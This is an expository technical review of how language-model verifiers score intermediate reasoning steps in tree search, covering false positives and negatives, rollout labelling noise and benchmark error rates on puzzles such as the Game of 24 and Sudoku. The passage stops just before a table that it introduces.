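# Language models as verifiers of intermediate reasoning steps: false positives, false negatives and their effect on search

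## How a language model scores partial solutions, and how search uses the scores

Language models usually solve multi-step problems by writing out their reasoning in order. Each step depends on the ones before it, so one early mistake can spoil the whole solution. Search can reduce this risk by generating several candidate steps at each point, estimating which look promising, and focusing computing time on those. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues were already describing problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions in the 1950s.

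Such a system has three parts. The generator, a language model, proposes next steps. The step verifier scores the partial solution that each proposed step produces. The search procedure, which is ordinary program code, uses the scores to pick the partial solutions that the generator will extend next. Earlier game-playing programs were organized the same way, with a scoring function that engineers wrote by hand (Deep Blue, for chess) or trained on games (AlphaGo, for Go). Now the step verifier is often a language model too, sometimes the same one as the generator with a different prompt. This makes search possible on problems for which nobody can write down a formula for progress, but the verifier can make mistakes, and its scores determine which partial solutions the search abandons.

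A state consists of the problem and the steps taken so far. A state is viable if at least one continuation reaches a correct solution, and a dead end if none does.

### The Game of 24

In one arithmetic puzzle, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Every step replaces two numbers with one, so three steps finish the game. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a step valid if it obeys the rules, and viable if it can also still lead to a solution. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 is viable because it leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 9 = 13 is valid but not viable. It leaves 10, 13 and 13, which is a dead end because no combination of those three numbers makes 24.

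A step verifier makes a false positive when it rates 10, 13, 13 as promising, perhaps because 10 + 13 = 23 is one short of 24. It makes a false negative when it rates 4, 4, 10 as hopeless, perhaps after trying only 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 and 4 × 10 − 4 = 36.

A false positive wastes effort, because the generator keeps extending a state that cannot reach 24. A false negative can make the search fail, but it doesn't always. This puzzle can also be solved by starting with 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 10 = 3 or 9 + 10 = 19. (The last one leaves 4, 13 and 19, and (19 − 13) × 4 = 24.) A search that wrongly drops 4, 4, 10 fails only if it also drops the other viable states or never generates them.

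The game is small enough for a short program to try every sequence of steps and label every state as viable or dead. Chen and colleagues count at most 48 possible first steps, 24 second steps and 8 third steps, which makes 9,216 sequences. An exhaustive search like this is not possible for mathematical proofs or computer programs, where even the meaning of a correct score is open to dispute.

### Tree of Thoughts

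Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) popularized this kind of search with language models in *Tree of Thoughts*, using GPT-4, then the strongest model available. They call each step a "thought", and its size depends on the task: an equation in the Game of 24, a word or two in a crossword, or a whole plan in a writing exercise. The generator samples several candidates independently when thoughts are long, and lists several in one response when they are short, to avoid duplicates.

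Yao and colleagues scored states in two ways. In the first, they used a "value prompt" to have the model label each state on its own as sure, likely or impossible. The model bases its label on a few quick attempts to finish the puzzle and on common sense, such as recognizing that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24.

Chen and colleagues printed the version of the prompt they wrote for smaller open models. It contains three worked examples. In the first, 4, 4 and 10, the sample reasoning fails twice, then reaches 24 and ends in "confident" (their word for "sure"). The second, 11 and 12, ends in "impossible". In the third, 5, 7 and 8, the sample reasoning reaches 20 and 21 and ends in "likely" because the numbers are in a reasonable range. But no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24, so the prompt's example of a likely state is a dead end. A middle label is defensible for a verifier that can't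 check everything, but it covers both viable states and dead ends, so the search has to keep both.

The second way is voting, in which the model compares several states and picks the most promising one. Yao and colleagues used this for creative writing, where it is hard to score a state on its own. GPT-4 drafted five plans for a passage, voted five times on which was best, wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. A vote ranks only the states included in it. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that it gives no value on a common scale, so a search cannot use it to compare states from different parts of the tree.

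Because a language model's output is partly random, Yao and colleagues asked for three ratings of each state in the Game of 24. Software then has to turn the labels into numbers. Sharon's example uses 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible". On that scale, a viable state rated "maybe", "maybe" and "impossible" totals 2, while a dead end rated "maybe" three times totals 3 and ranks above it. Repeating the rating reduces the effect of random errors, but not of mistakes that the model makes every time.

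For the Game of 24, a breadth-first search extended every surviving state by one step, scored the results and kept the best five. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning without search, 45% when the search kept one state per step, and 74% when it kept five. For 5×5 crosswords, a depth-first search followed one line of guesses until the model rated some remaining clue impossible to fill, then backed up. This search got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for written-out reasoning, even though the model sometimes ruled out correct words.

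### Kinds of step verifier

The verifier in Tree of Thoughts is a prompted general-purpose language model that receives a state and an instruction to rate it. It needs no further training and can give a number, a label or a comparison. When the generator also rates the states, developers don't have to collect data for a second model or maintain it.

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step of a solution. The older outcome reward model scores only finished solutions. A search can use a PRM's scores before a solution is complete, but training a PRM requires labels for individual steps, which are expensive when people write them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the difficulty of building reliable reward models among the field's main obstacles.

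Value models predict the chance that a state will end in a correct answer. Wei and colleagues separate the value of a whole partial solution from the reward for its latest step. In the Game of 24, for example, a scorer that checks the latest step for correctness should give 4 + 9 = 13 full marks, but a good value model should score the resulting state close to zero because it is unlikely to lead to 24. In practice, the two terms are not always kept distinct, and a search may use either kind of score to judge how promising a partial solution is.

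A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict, so developers can use more computation to make the checking more careful. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) did this by adding phrases such as "Let me double check" after a verification to prompt another round, up to four rounds in all. It varied the phrase because reusing the same one led the model to repeat its previous round. A generative verifier can be a prompted model or a PRM, so this category overlaps with the others.

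All of these produce estimates. Sharon compared the designs of twelve published set-ups and found none that used an explicit model of the problem to compute exactly how promising a partial solution was. Several could check a finished answer by evaluating an expression or running tests, but any guidance before that point came from learned models.

### What each search procedure does with a score

**Beam search** keeps a fixed number of states at each step and prunes the rest, never continuing them. The breadth-first search in Tree of Thoughts is a beam search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes the version now common in mathematical reasoning, which has two settings, N and M. The generator writes N first steps, the verifier picks the best N/M, and the generator writes M continuations of each survivor, bringing the total back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, four states survive each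 round. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or reach a maximum depth.

Beam search uses the scores only to rank states when it decides which to keep. A viable state with a decent score can still be dropped because four dead ends scored slightly better, so false positives can lose a viable state just as a false negative can. The search cannot go back to a dropped state, even if the states it kept all fail, though another line of reasoning may happen to reach the same position. For example, 10 − 4 followed by 13 − 9 leaves the same numbers as the two steps in the opposite order.

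Diverse verifier tree search, a variant of beam search, splits the budget into N/M separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each, so that one cluster of overrated states cannot fill every place. Lookahead search, another variant, has the generator continue each candidate for up to k more steps and bases the candidate's score on the state it reaches. As *LATTS* (2025) describes it, the generator continues without randomness, and setting k = 0 gives ordinary beam search. Lookahead requires extra generation at every step, which *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) counts against the method's budget.

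**Best-first search** keeps every state it has generated, at any depth, in a queue and always extends the one with the best score. In Sharon's toy-block example, the goal is to put block C on block B. A state's score is the number of moves made plus the estimated number remaining, and lower is better. After two moves, the search compares two candidates for the third. Putting C on B scores 3 + 0 = 3, while moving B to the table scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the search chooses the first and finishes.

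If the verifier had wrongly estimated five remaining moves for the first candidate, that candidate's total would have been 8, and the search would have tried the other one first. The better candidate would still have been in the queue, because a poor score in best-first search only delays a candidate. The search can recover from the mistake while its budget lasts, but a dead end whose descendants all score well can use up the whole budget. A* search, the classical form of the method, guarantees the shortest solution if the estimate never exceeds the true number of remaining moves. A language model's estimates are not guaranteed to meet that condition.

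**Depth-first search with pruning** follows one line of reasoning downwards, using the scores to choose which candidate to try first. If a state scores at or below a threshold, the search abandons everything beneath it, backs up to the parent and tries the next candidate.

When a search prunes branches that score below a threshold, it can recover from a false positive by backtracking once the branch fails, losing only the steps spent there. It can't recover this way from a false negative, because it never enters the branch. When Yao and colleagues turned off backtracking in their crossword experiments and let the model keep filling in the most promising word, overwriting earlier ones if necessary, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%. Sharon notes that if the scores are poorly calibrated, the threshold may not prune anything, which leaves the number of branches unbounded.

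**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) spreads its effort over many passes through the tree and keeps statistics as it goes. Each pass has four parts. The search first walks down from the root, choosing at every state the child with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where Q is the child's average score so far, n the number of visits to the child, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant that sets how much to favour neglected children. At the bottom the search adds one or more new states. It then evaluates them, either by a rollout (one completion of the partial solution to its end) or with the step verifier's score. Finally it passes the result back up the path and updates the averages. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics problems, and note that some systems also weight the choice by how probable the generator found each step.

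The score here is one observation among several, and later ones can outweigh it. Suppose the search has visited two states once each: the dead end 10, 13, 13, which the verifier scored 0.7, and the viable 4, 4, 10, which it scored 0.2. With c = 1 the formula gives 1.53 and 1.03, so the search returns to the dead end. If that visit yields a score of 0, the dead end's average drops to 0.35, the formula gives 1.09 against 1.25, and the search visits the viable state next. If the verifier instead keeps scoring the dead end's descendants at 0.7, the search makes three such visits rather than one before it turns to the viable state. Persistent errors therefore delay the correction, and the delays add up across a deep tree. Some systems pass up the best score found below a state instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend this for code, where tests are reliable. With a fallible verifier,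 a single inflated score would determine the state's value, however low the other scores were.

MCTS also suits language models because it visits the same state repeatedly. Unlike in chess, where each position has a fixed list of legal moves, a generator may propose different steps each time it is given the same state, so another visit may produce a step that earlier ones missed.

### Repeated sampling and best-of-N

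Repeated sampling is a simpler alternative to search. The generator writes many complete solutions independently, without any scoring along the way. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of these solutions is correct. To choose one answer, the system can take the most frequent answer (majority voting) or have a verifier score the finished solutions and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N). *LATTS* describes a hybrid that weights each solution's vote by the verifier's score for its last step.

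*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search and best-of-N as settings of one algorithm that differ in how often the verifier scores the work. In beam search it scores every step, and in best-of-N it scores only the finished solutions. Best-of-N therefore cannot discard a viable partial solution, though a verifier error can still lead it to choose the wrong finished one. It also cannot redirect effort, so a sample that goes wrong in its first line is still generated to the end and uses as much compute as a good one. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of GPT-4's written-out solutions had already failed after the first step.

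They also compared the two approaches using similar numbers of generated tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Sampling a hundred independent solutions per puzzle took about 6,700 tokens and produced at least one correct solution for 49% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts took about 5,500 tokens and solved 74%, although it cost more, at $0.74 a puzzle against $0.47. Counting the 49% as solved assumes that somebody can pick the correct solution out of the hundred, which is easy in a game where anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. Where checking is harder, best-of-100 would depend on a verifier to find the correct solution and could at most match that figure.

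## What makes a score right or wrong, and how the truth is established

Judging whether a verifier scored a partial solution correctly requires knowing the right score. Researchers use at least three standards for this, often without saying which, and a score can be right by one and wrong by another.

### Correct so far, viable, or likely to be finished

Correctness depends only on the steps already written. Let C(s) = 1 if no step in the state s contains an error, and 0 otherwise. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) count a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. If the model never goes back to correct earlier steps, C can only change from 1 to 0 as the solution grows, because every extension of a flawed solution still contains the flaw.

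A state is viable, with V(s) = 1, if some continuation leads to a correct solution. Otherwise it is a dead end, with V(s) = 0. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines V recursively. A finished solution has value 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and an unfinished state has the highest value among the states one step later. The definition does not depend on any particular generator.

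The success chance, P(s), is the probability that a given generator, continuing from s, ends with a correct solution. It follows a similar recursion, but replaces the maximum with an average over possible next steps, weighted by how often the generator writes each one. The same state can therefore have a high P with one generator and a low P with another.

| State | Correct so far? | Viable? | Likely to be finished? |
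|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 13, 13, after the step 4 + 9 = 13 | Yes | No | No |
| 3, 8, 8/3, after the step 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 | Yes | Yes | Not by a generator that avoids fractions |
| A written solution containing 17 × 6 = 112 | No | Only if repairs count | Yes, by a generator that rechecks its arithmetic |

The first row is the dead end from the earlier Game of 24 example. The second comes from a harder puzzle, 3, 3, 8 and 8. Its state is viable because 3 − 8/3 = 1/3 and 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24. A generator that rarely tries fractions will almost never find this solution, so a search using that generator gains little by keeping the state.

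In the third row, the generator may correct itself on the next line, writing that 17 × 6 is 102, and go on to the right answer. Whether the state was viable depends on what counts as a correct solution. Cinquin and colleagues require valid intermediate steps as well as a correct result, so under their definition the state was not viable. If only the final answer counts, nearly every state in written reasoning is viable, because the generator can discard its work and start again as long as it has room. Dead ends are therefore easier to define in puzzles where a player cannot take back a number than in written mathematics.

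A model's name does not establish which standard applies. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) reserves the term PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) does the same but notes that other researchers also use the term for value models. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) applied both standards, marking the first step that either was incorrect or made the correct solution unreachable unless someone revised that step. Under this rule, 4 + 9 = 13 is an error even though the sum is right.

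For search, the most useful quantity is the chance that the generator being used will succeed. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a search guided by correctness assumes that correct steps lead to the correct answer. That assumption fails for the step 4 + 9 = 13, which is correct but does not lead to the correct answer. Correctness matters more when somebody will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof.

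A step can also be correct and leave the correct answer reachable without making progress. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels. Its annotators marked such steps "neutral" and kept "positive" for correct steps that also made progress. In the first phase of the work, solutions could continue from neutral steps, and many stalled in long runs of reasonable remarks. Some later methods reward progress directly. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a reward equal to a state's chance of success plus a multiple of the change in that chance since the previous step.

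### Labels from people and from proof checkers

Measuring a verifier's errors requires states whose true status is known. Human experts usually judge whether a state is correct. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in each of 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, or to confirm that there was none. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad-level).

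The annotators stopped at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution derives x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be correct but use the wrong value.

Even with this simplification and reference solutions to consult, the experts often disagreed. Three of them examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth if necessary until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, almost all because no three experts agreed. The first three experts had agreed on 67% of the flawed solutions kept from GSM8K, but only 48% of those kept from Omni-MATH. The benchmark thus contains the clearer cases, and verifiers may well do worse on solutions that the experts disagreed about.

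A proof checker can replace the experts if the steps can be translated into a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps of ordinary mathematical prose by whether their translations pass Lean, a program that checks proofs. This removes disagreement between experts, but the labels can still be wrong. One step in *LeanPRM* relied on the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. Its translation named the library lemma in a form that the installed version did not accept, so a sound step failed the check.

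Lean also sets a stricter standard than ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. In some solutions, a verifier trained on Lean labels should therefore flag an earlier step than the ProcessBench annotators did. Such early flags rose from 158 to 379 between the 532nd and 1,332nd training updates. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but did not test the explanation directly, and some of the early flags may be mistakes.

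### Labels from exhaustive search and from rollouts

In the Game of 24, exhaustive search determines viability exactly by applying the recursion for V backwards from the finished games. This is impossible for written mathematics because the next step can be any text.

Rollouts are the common substitute for human annotation. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a language model, the "completer", finish the partial solution N times and compared each final answer with the known one. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the share of completions that reach it. With eight completions per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

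The soft label estimates the completer's chance of success, and the hard label roughly tests whether a step is viable. Neither directly measures whether the step is correct, yet developers often train PRMs on them as if they did.

Hard labelling can mislabel a viable state as dead by chance. If the completer succeeds from a state with probability p, all N rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. A state with a 5% chance of success is therefore labelled dead about 44% of the time with 16 rollouts (0.95^16) and about 66% of the time with eight. Getting this error rate below 5% takes 59 rollouts.

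Such misses also distort the measurement of verifiers. Yu and colleagues used 16 rollouts on MATH problems, and four on GSM8K, to decide whether a candidate could still lead to the right answer. If every rollout from a viable candidate fails, a verifier that wrongly rejects the candidate is scored as correct, and one that rightly accepts it is scored as having made a false positive.

More rollouts make the opposite error, giving a flawed solution a good label, more likely. Suppose 10% of the completions of a flawed solution reach the right answer, because the completer repairs the mistake or gets lucky. The chance that at least one rollout succeeds, which is enough for a good label, is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with 16.

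Wang and colleagues found signs of this in their data. They labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels from four rollouts matched 86% of their labels. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as rollouts increased, but they are imprecise with only a few. With eight rollouts and a true success chance of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points.

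### How noisy rollout labels are in practice

Rollout labels agree less with human labels on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K, which covers MATH problems. Across seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the rollout labels were only 61% to 67% accurate, and the largest models did no better than the smallest.

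They also show how a verifier trained on such labels can go wrong. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly factors 10,101 into 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100 and gave 86.7 to the next step, which named 481 as the largest prime factor.

Xie and colleagues argue that correctness depends on the reasoning itself and should not vary with the model that completes it. By that standard, a "good" label on a flawed but repairable solution is noise. The same label can be accurate if it is meant to measure the chance of success, since the completing model does reach the answer. More rollouts can reduce errors like the 44% above, which come from sampling too little, but they cannot resolve this disagreement about what the label should measure.

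The completer's ability affects which labelling error is more common. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts from every step of the ProcessBench solutions, using four different completers. They compared the first step from which all eight rollouts failed with the first error marked by experts. When the rollouts placed the error too early, the completer usually seldom solved the problem even from scratch, so its failures made correct steps look wrong. The rollouts placed the error too late when the completer could repair the first mistakes. These late placements were concentrated on problems that the completer often solved when it was a relatively strong Qwen model, but were spread more evenly for a weaker Llama model. Using a stronger completer therefore does not eliminate labelling errors, because it also repairs more flawed solutions.

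Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the training labels affects a verifier. They trained PRMs on rollout labels, on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step, and on the human labels in PRM800K. The first two sets of labels cover the same 860,000 solutions. The ProcessBench F1 score in the table combines a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must identify the first wrong step, with its accuracy on correct ones, where it must flag nothing. Best-of-8 accuracy is the share of problems for which the PRM, choosing among eight solutions, picks one with the right final answer.

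| Source of labels | Solutions | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1, four collections | Average best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on Olympiad problems, as expected if they fail where the completer fails. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 87% for the one trained on human labels. Only the rollout and judge results compare label quality directly, because the human labels cover different solutions.

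The judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the first error in only about 40% of the solutions, so at least one of them must have been wrong in the other 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this agreement to filter their training data. They also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring only one worked best, and stricter thresholds produced worse PRMs, which suggests that rejecting correct steps did more harm on their data than accepting flawed ones.

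The last column reverses the order of the averages, though the differences are small. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A verifier that correctly marks such solutions down can lose accuracy in best-of-8. A researcher who judges PRMs by best-of-8 alone may therefore prefer one that is worse at finding errors.

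### Error rates, and what happens when viable states are rare

Once the true labels are fixed, a verifier that accepts or rejects states has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of dead ends it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of viable states it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted states that are viable. Recall is the share of viable states the verifier accepts, which equals one minus the false-negative rate.

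These definitions treat "viable" as the positive class, but many publications do the reverse. Jia and colleagues give the label 1 to solutions that contain an error, while Math-Shepherd gives it to promising steps. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols in biology, uses 1 for a correct step in its stored labels but treats an error as the positive class in its detection measures. A recall of 90% on those measures means that the verifier catches 90% of the wrong steps and accepts the other 10%, which for a search is a false-positive rate of 10%. It doesn't measure how many good steps the verifier rejects. Readers who compare "false positives" across papers need to check which class each paper treats as positive.

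Low error rates do not guarantee that most accepted states are good. Suppose that a search has generated 1,000 states, of which 5% are viable, and that both error rates are 10%. Of the 50 viable states, the verifier accepts 45. Of the 950 dead ends, it accepts 95. So 45 of the 140 accepted states are viable, which is a precision of about 32%. In general, if b is the share of states that are viable,

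precision = b × (1 − FNR) ÷ [b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the two error rates. With half of the states viable, the same verifier would have a precision of 90%. To reach 90% when only 5% are viable, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The filtering still helps, because it raises the share of viable states from 5% to 32%, but two thirds of the remaining effort goes to dead ends.

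Plain accuracy doesn't show this. The verifier in the example is right about 900 of the 1,000 states, but one that rejected every state would be right about 950 and would end the search. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two numbers, 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is low if either number is low. In machine learning these are usually precision and recall, which give an F1 of 0.47 here. ProcessBench instead uses the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. For the PRM trained on the judge's labels, these were 24.7% and 97.1% on OlympiadBench, which gives an F1 of 39.4, while their ordinary average is 60.9.

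ProcessBench computes accuracy separately for flawed and correct solutions, so the proportion of flawed solutions does not affect the expected score. This makes it easier to compare verifiers across collections, but a developer cannot determine from the score alone what share of accepted states will be viable in a search where viable states are rare.

### Why a good classifier can still rank badly

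Beam search depends on how the verifier ranks states, which error rates at a single threshold don't fully capture. Suppose the verifier in the example accepts every state scoring above 0.5, and gives 0.8 to the 45 viable states it accepts and 0.9 to the 95 dead ends it accepts. Both error rates are still 10%, but a beam search that keeps the best 50 states will keep only dead ends. Conversely, a verifier that scores viable states at 0.4 and dead ends at 0.3 rejects everything at a threshold of 0.5, but it ranks the states perfectly and would work well in a beam search.

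Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen viable state scores higher than a randomly chosen dead end. Researchers usually report it as AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. If they pool states from many problems, a verifier can get a high AUC just by giving high scores to easy problems, which does not help a search choose between states of the same problem. AUC can also be nearly equal for verifiers that differ on other measures. When Lee and colleagues compared PRMs trained with four automatic labelling methods, the models' AUCs all lay between 0.757 and 0.766, but their scores on PRMBench, another test of step-level judgement, ranged from 38.8 to 60.7.

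Calibration is a separate property. A verifier is calibrated if, among the states it scores at 0.7, 70% are viable. Depth-first search with a fixed threshold needs scores with a stable meaning, whereas beam search needs only the right order. Calibration does not ensure good ranking. In the example, a verifier that gave every state 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between states.

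Some studies report a correlation between the scores and the eventual outcome. Cinquin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between a PRM's scores near the end of a solution and the correctness of its final answer, and about 0.37 for scores ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM is less reliable at intermediate steps. Some decline would occur even if the PRM estimated the chance of success perfectly. A state with a true 60% chance of success fails in about four out of ten completions, and no score for that state can predict which ones. The correlation therefore reflects both the verifier's errors and uncertainty about what the generator will do next.

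Yu and colleagues use a measure better suited to beam search. They check whether the verifier keeps at least one candidate that can still lead to the right answer, at each selection step where such a candidate exists. A verifier can succeed by this measure even if it misjudges most candidates, but a few misjudgments are enough for it to fail if they make it discard every candidate that could lead to the right answer.

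## Error rates on puzzles where every dead end is known

Some puzzles are small enough for a program to follow every line of play to its end. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, counted an average of 3,698 states in the full tree of a Game of 24 puzzle, and a computer can label them all as solvable or dead ends almost instantly. Researchers can use these labels to measure a verifier's false positive and false negative rates without relying on annotators, who may disagree, or rollouts, which can fail even from a solvable state.

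### Half-finished puzzles

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FINEREASON*, tested whether six models could recognise dead ends in Sudoku, the Game of 24, graph colouring and logic grid puzzles. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. In a logic grid puzzle, the player uses written clues to work out which items belong together, such as people, cakes and prices. A program explored each puzzle one small move at a time and labelled a state solvable if it found a solution anywhere beneath it in the search tree. The researchers sampled 500 states per puzzle type, from all depths of the tree, and asked the models whether each state could still lead to a solution. They let the models reason in writing but told them not to solve the puzzle by programming.

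In the prompt's Sudoku example, ten cells are empty, all in the bottom two rows. Putting a 1 in the third cell of the eighth row breaks no rule, because the row, column and block have no other 1. But the sixth cell of that row can hold only a 1, since its column already contains the other eight digits. The move therefore creates a dead end, which a model can notice only by looking at a different part of the board.

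The prompt also shows the model one next move that the program has already found to fail. A verifier in a tree search doesn't normally get this hint, so its error rates could differ from those measured here.

*FINEREASON* treats "unsolvable" as the positive class. Its recall is therefore the share of dead ends that a model catches, and the false-positive rate, as defined earlier, is one minus that recall. The false-negative rate takes a little more arithmetic. On Sudoku, where the sample had 250 dead ends and 250 viable states, GPT-4o had a recall of 6.4% and a precision of 80%:

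- It caught 0.064 × 250 = 16 dead ends and accepted the other 234, a false-positive rate of 94%.
- Those 16 were 80% of the states it called unsolvable, so it called 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 states unsolvable.
- The remaining 4 were viable, which gives a false-negative rate of 4 ÷ 250, or about 2%.

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, detected dead ends with a recall of 73.2% and a precision of 86.7%. It caught 183 dead ends but called about 211 states unsolvable, so it rejected about 28 viable ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 27% and its false-negative rate 11%. The table gives both rates, converted from recall and precision, for three of the models, with the false-positive rate first.

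| Puzzle | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 94% / 2% | 13% / 48% | 27% / 11% |
| Graph colouring | 55% / 32% | 3% / 12% | 7% / 4% |
| Game of 24 | 4% / 30% | 5% / 2% | 4% / 1% |
| Logic grid puzzles | 52% / 28% | 8% / 22% | 6% / 33% |

GPT-4o would have been almost useless for pruning a Sudoku search. If 5% of the states were viable before filtering, 5.2% would be viable after filtering with GPT-4o, and about 15% after filtering with o1.

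On the grid puzzles, a model can have high overall accuracy and still reject many viable states. The sample had 406 dead ends and only 94 viable states, so a model that always answered "unsolvable" would have been right in 81% of cases. o1 was right in 88.8% but rejected 31 of the 94 viable states. A search that used its verdicts for pruning would lose a third of its viable states each time it checked them.

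### Why the errors change direction

Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models default to labelling a state solvable when a task exceeds their ability. They suggest that Sudoku is harder to judge because its search tree is much deeper than that of the Game of 24. Other models showed the same contrast. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 3% of the dead ends in Sudoku but 99% in the Game of 24, and Qwen2.5-72B caught 5% and 98%.

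This explains GPT-4o's Sudoku errors well enough, but not the rest of the table. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o made the opposite error, rejecting 76 of 250 viable states. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, rejected nearly half of the viable Sudoku states, so lengthy reasoning seems to have replaced a tendency to accept dead ends in Sudoku with a tendency to reject viable states.

One possible explanation is that the kind of error depends on what the model sees when its check is inconclusive. In the Game of 24, a model tries a few combinations, fails to reach 24 and takes that as evidence of a dead end. In Sudoku, it sees no repeated digit and takes that as evidence that the puzzle can still be solved. A model that reasons through a long chain of Sudoku deductions has more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can easily look like a contradiction in the puzzle. This explanation would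 account for all three patterns, but the *FINEREASON* experiments don't test it.

Sudoku states were also harder to judge when more cells were empty. This is a problem for search because the emptiest boards come first, and rejecting one discards every board that could have followed from it.

The researchers read o1's mistakes and sorted them by type. Most often, o1 misread the premises. According to one clue, the chocolate piece, Joey's cake and the $125 cake were three different cakes, but o1 priced Joey's cake at $125. It also left alternatives unexplored, overlooked conflicts, invented constraints and drew wrong conclusions from correct deductions. The model will tend to reject a viable state when it invents a constraint or leaves an alternative unexplored, and it will accept a dead end as viable when it overlooks a conflict.

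Models that judged states accurately did not necessarily solve puzzles well. o1 judged 97.4% of the Game of 24 states correctly but solved only 54.1% of the puzzles from the start. This comparison somewhat overstates its ability to judge states, because the sample includes late states with few numbers left to combine. In a second test, the models were given the true label of each state and had to make the next move, going forward from a viable state or back one step from a dead end. GPT-4o's accuracy in the Game of 24 fell from 82.6% when judging states to 23.0% when making moves. In Sudoku, the most frequent mistake across all models was failing to return to the previous state. That weakness matters less in a tree search, where ordinary code does the backtracking.

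### Finished solutions

Judging a finished solution should be easier because it requires no lookahead. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on this in four domains. In all four, a short program can check the answer by evaluating an expression in the Game of 24, comparing the colours of connected nodes in a graph, or following a plan step by step.

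The plans come from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about restacking blocks, and from Mystery Blocksworld, the same problem with disguised names for the actions and conditions.

GPT-4 also generated the solutions. If it marked one wrong, it wrote a critique and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives its error rates as a verifier, then how many of the 100 problems in each domain it solved at the first attempt, when it checked its own answers, and when a program checked them and returned only whether each was right.

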